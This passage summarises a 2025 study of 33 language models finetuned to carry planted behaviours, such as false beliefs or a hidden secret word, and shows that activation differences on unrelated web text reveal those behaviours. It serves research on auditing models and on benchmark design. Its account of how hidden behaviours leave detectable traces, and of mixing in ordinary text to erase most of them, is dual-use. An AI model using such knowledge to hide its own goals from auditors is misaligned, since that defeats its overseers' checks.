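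Planting a behaviour can also distort scores by leaving traces that a model wouldn't have if it had learned the behaviour naturally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 language models that researchers had trained further on a narrow set of examples to give them a known behaviour, such as believing false facts or hiding a secret word. The 33 were made from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

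The researchers ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words, or added it to the model's activations while it generated text. The results often revealed the planted behaviour, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the most likely word was "Culinary".

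A language model given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the extra training as one that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A benchmark built from such models could therefore overstate how well a method would find behaviour that a model acquired through broader training.

Mixing ordinary text into the extra training removed most of the traces, but sometimes the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.
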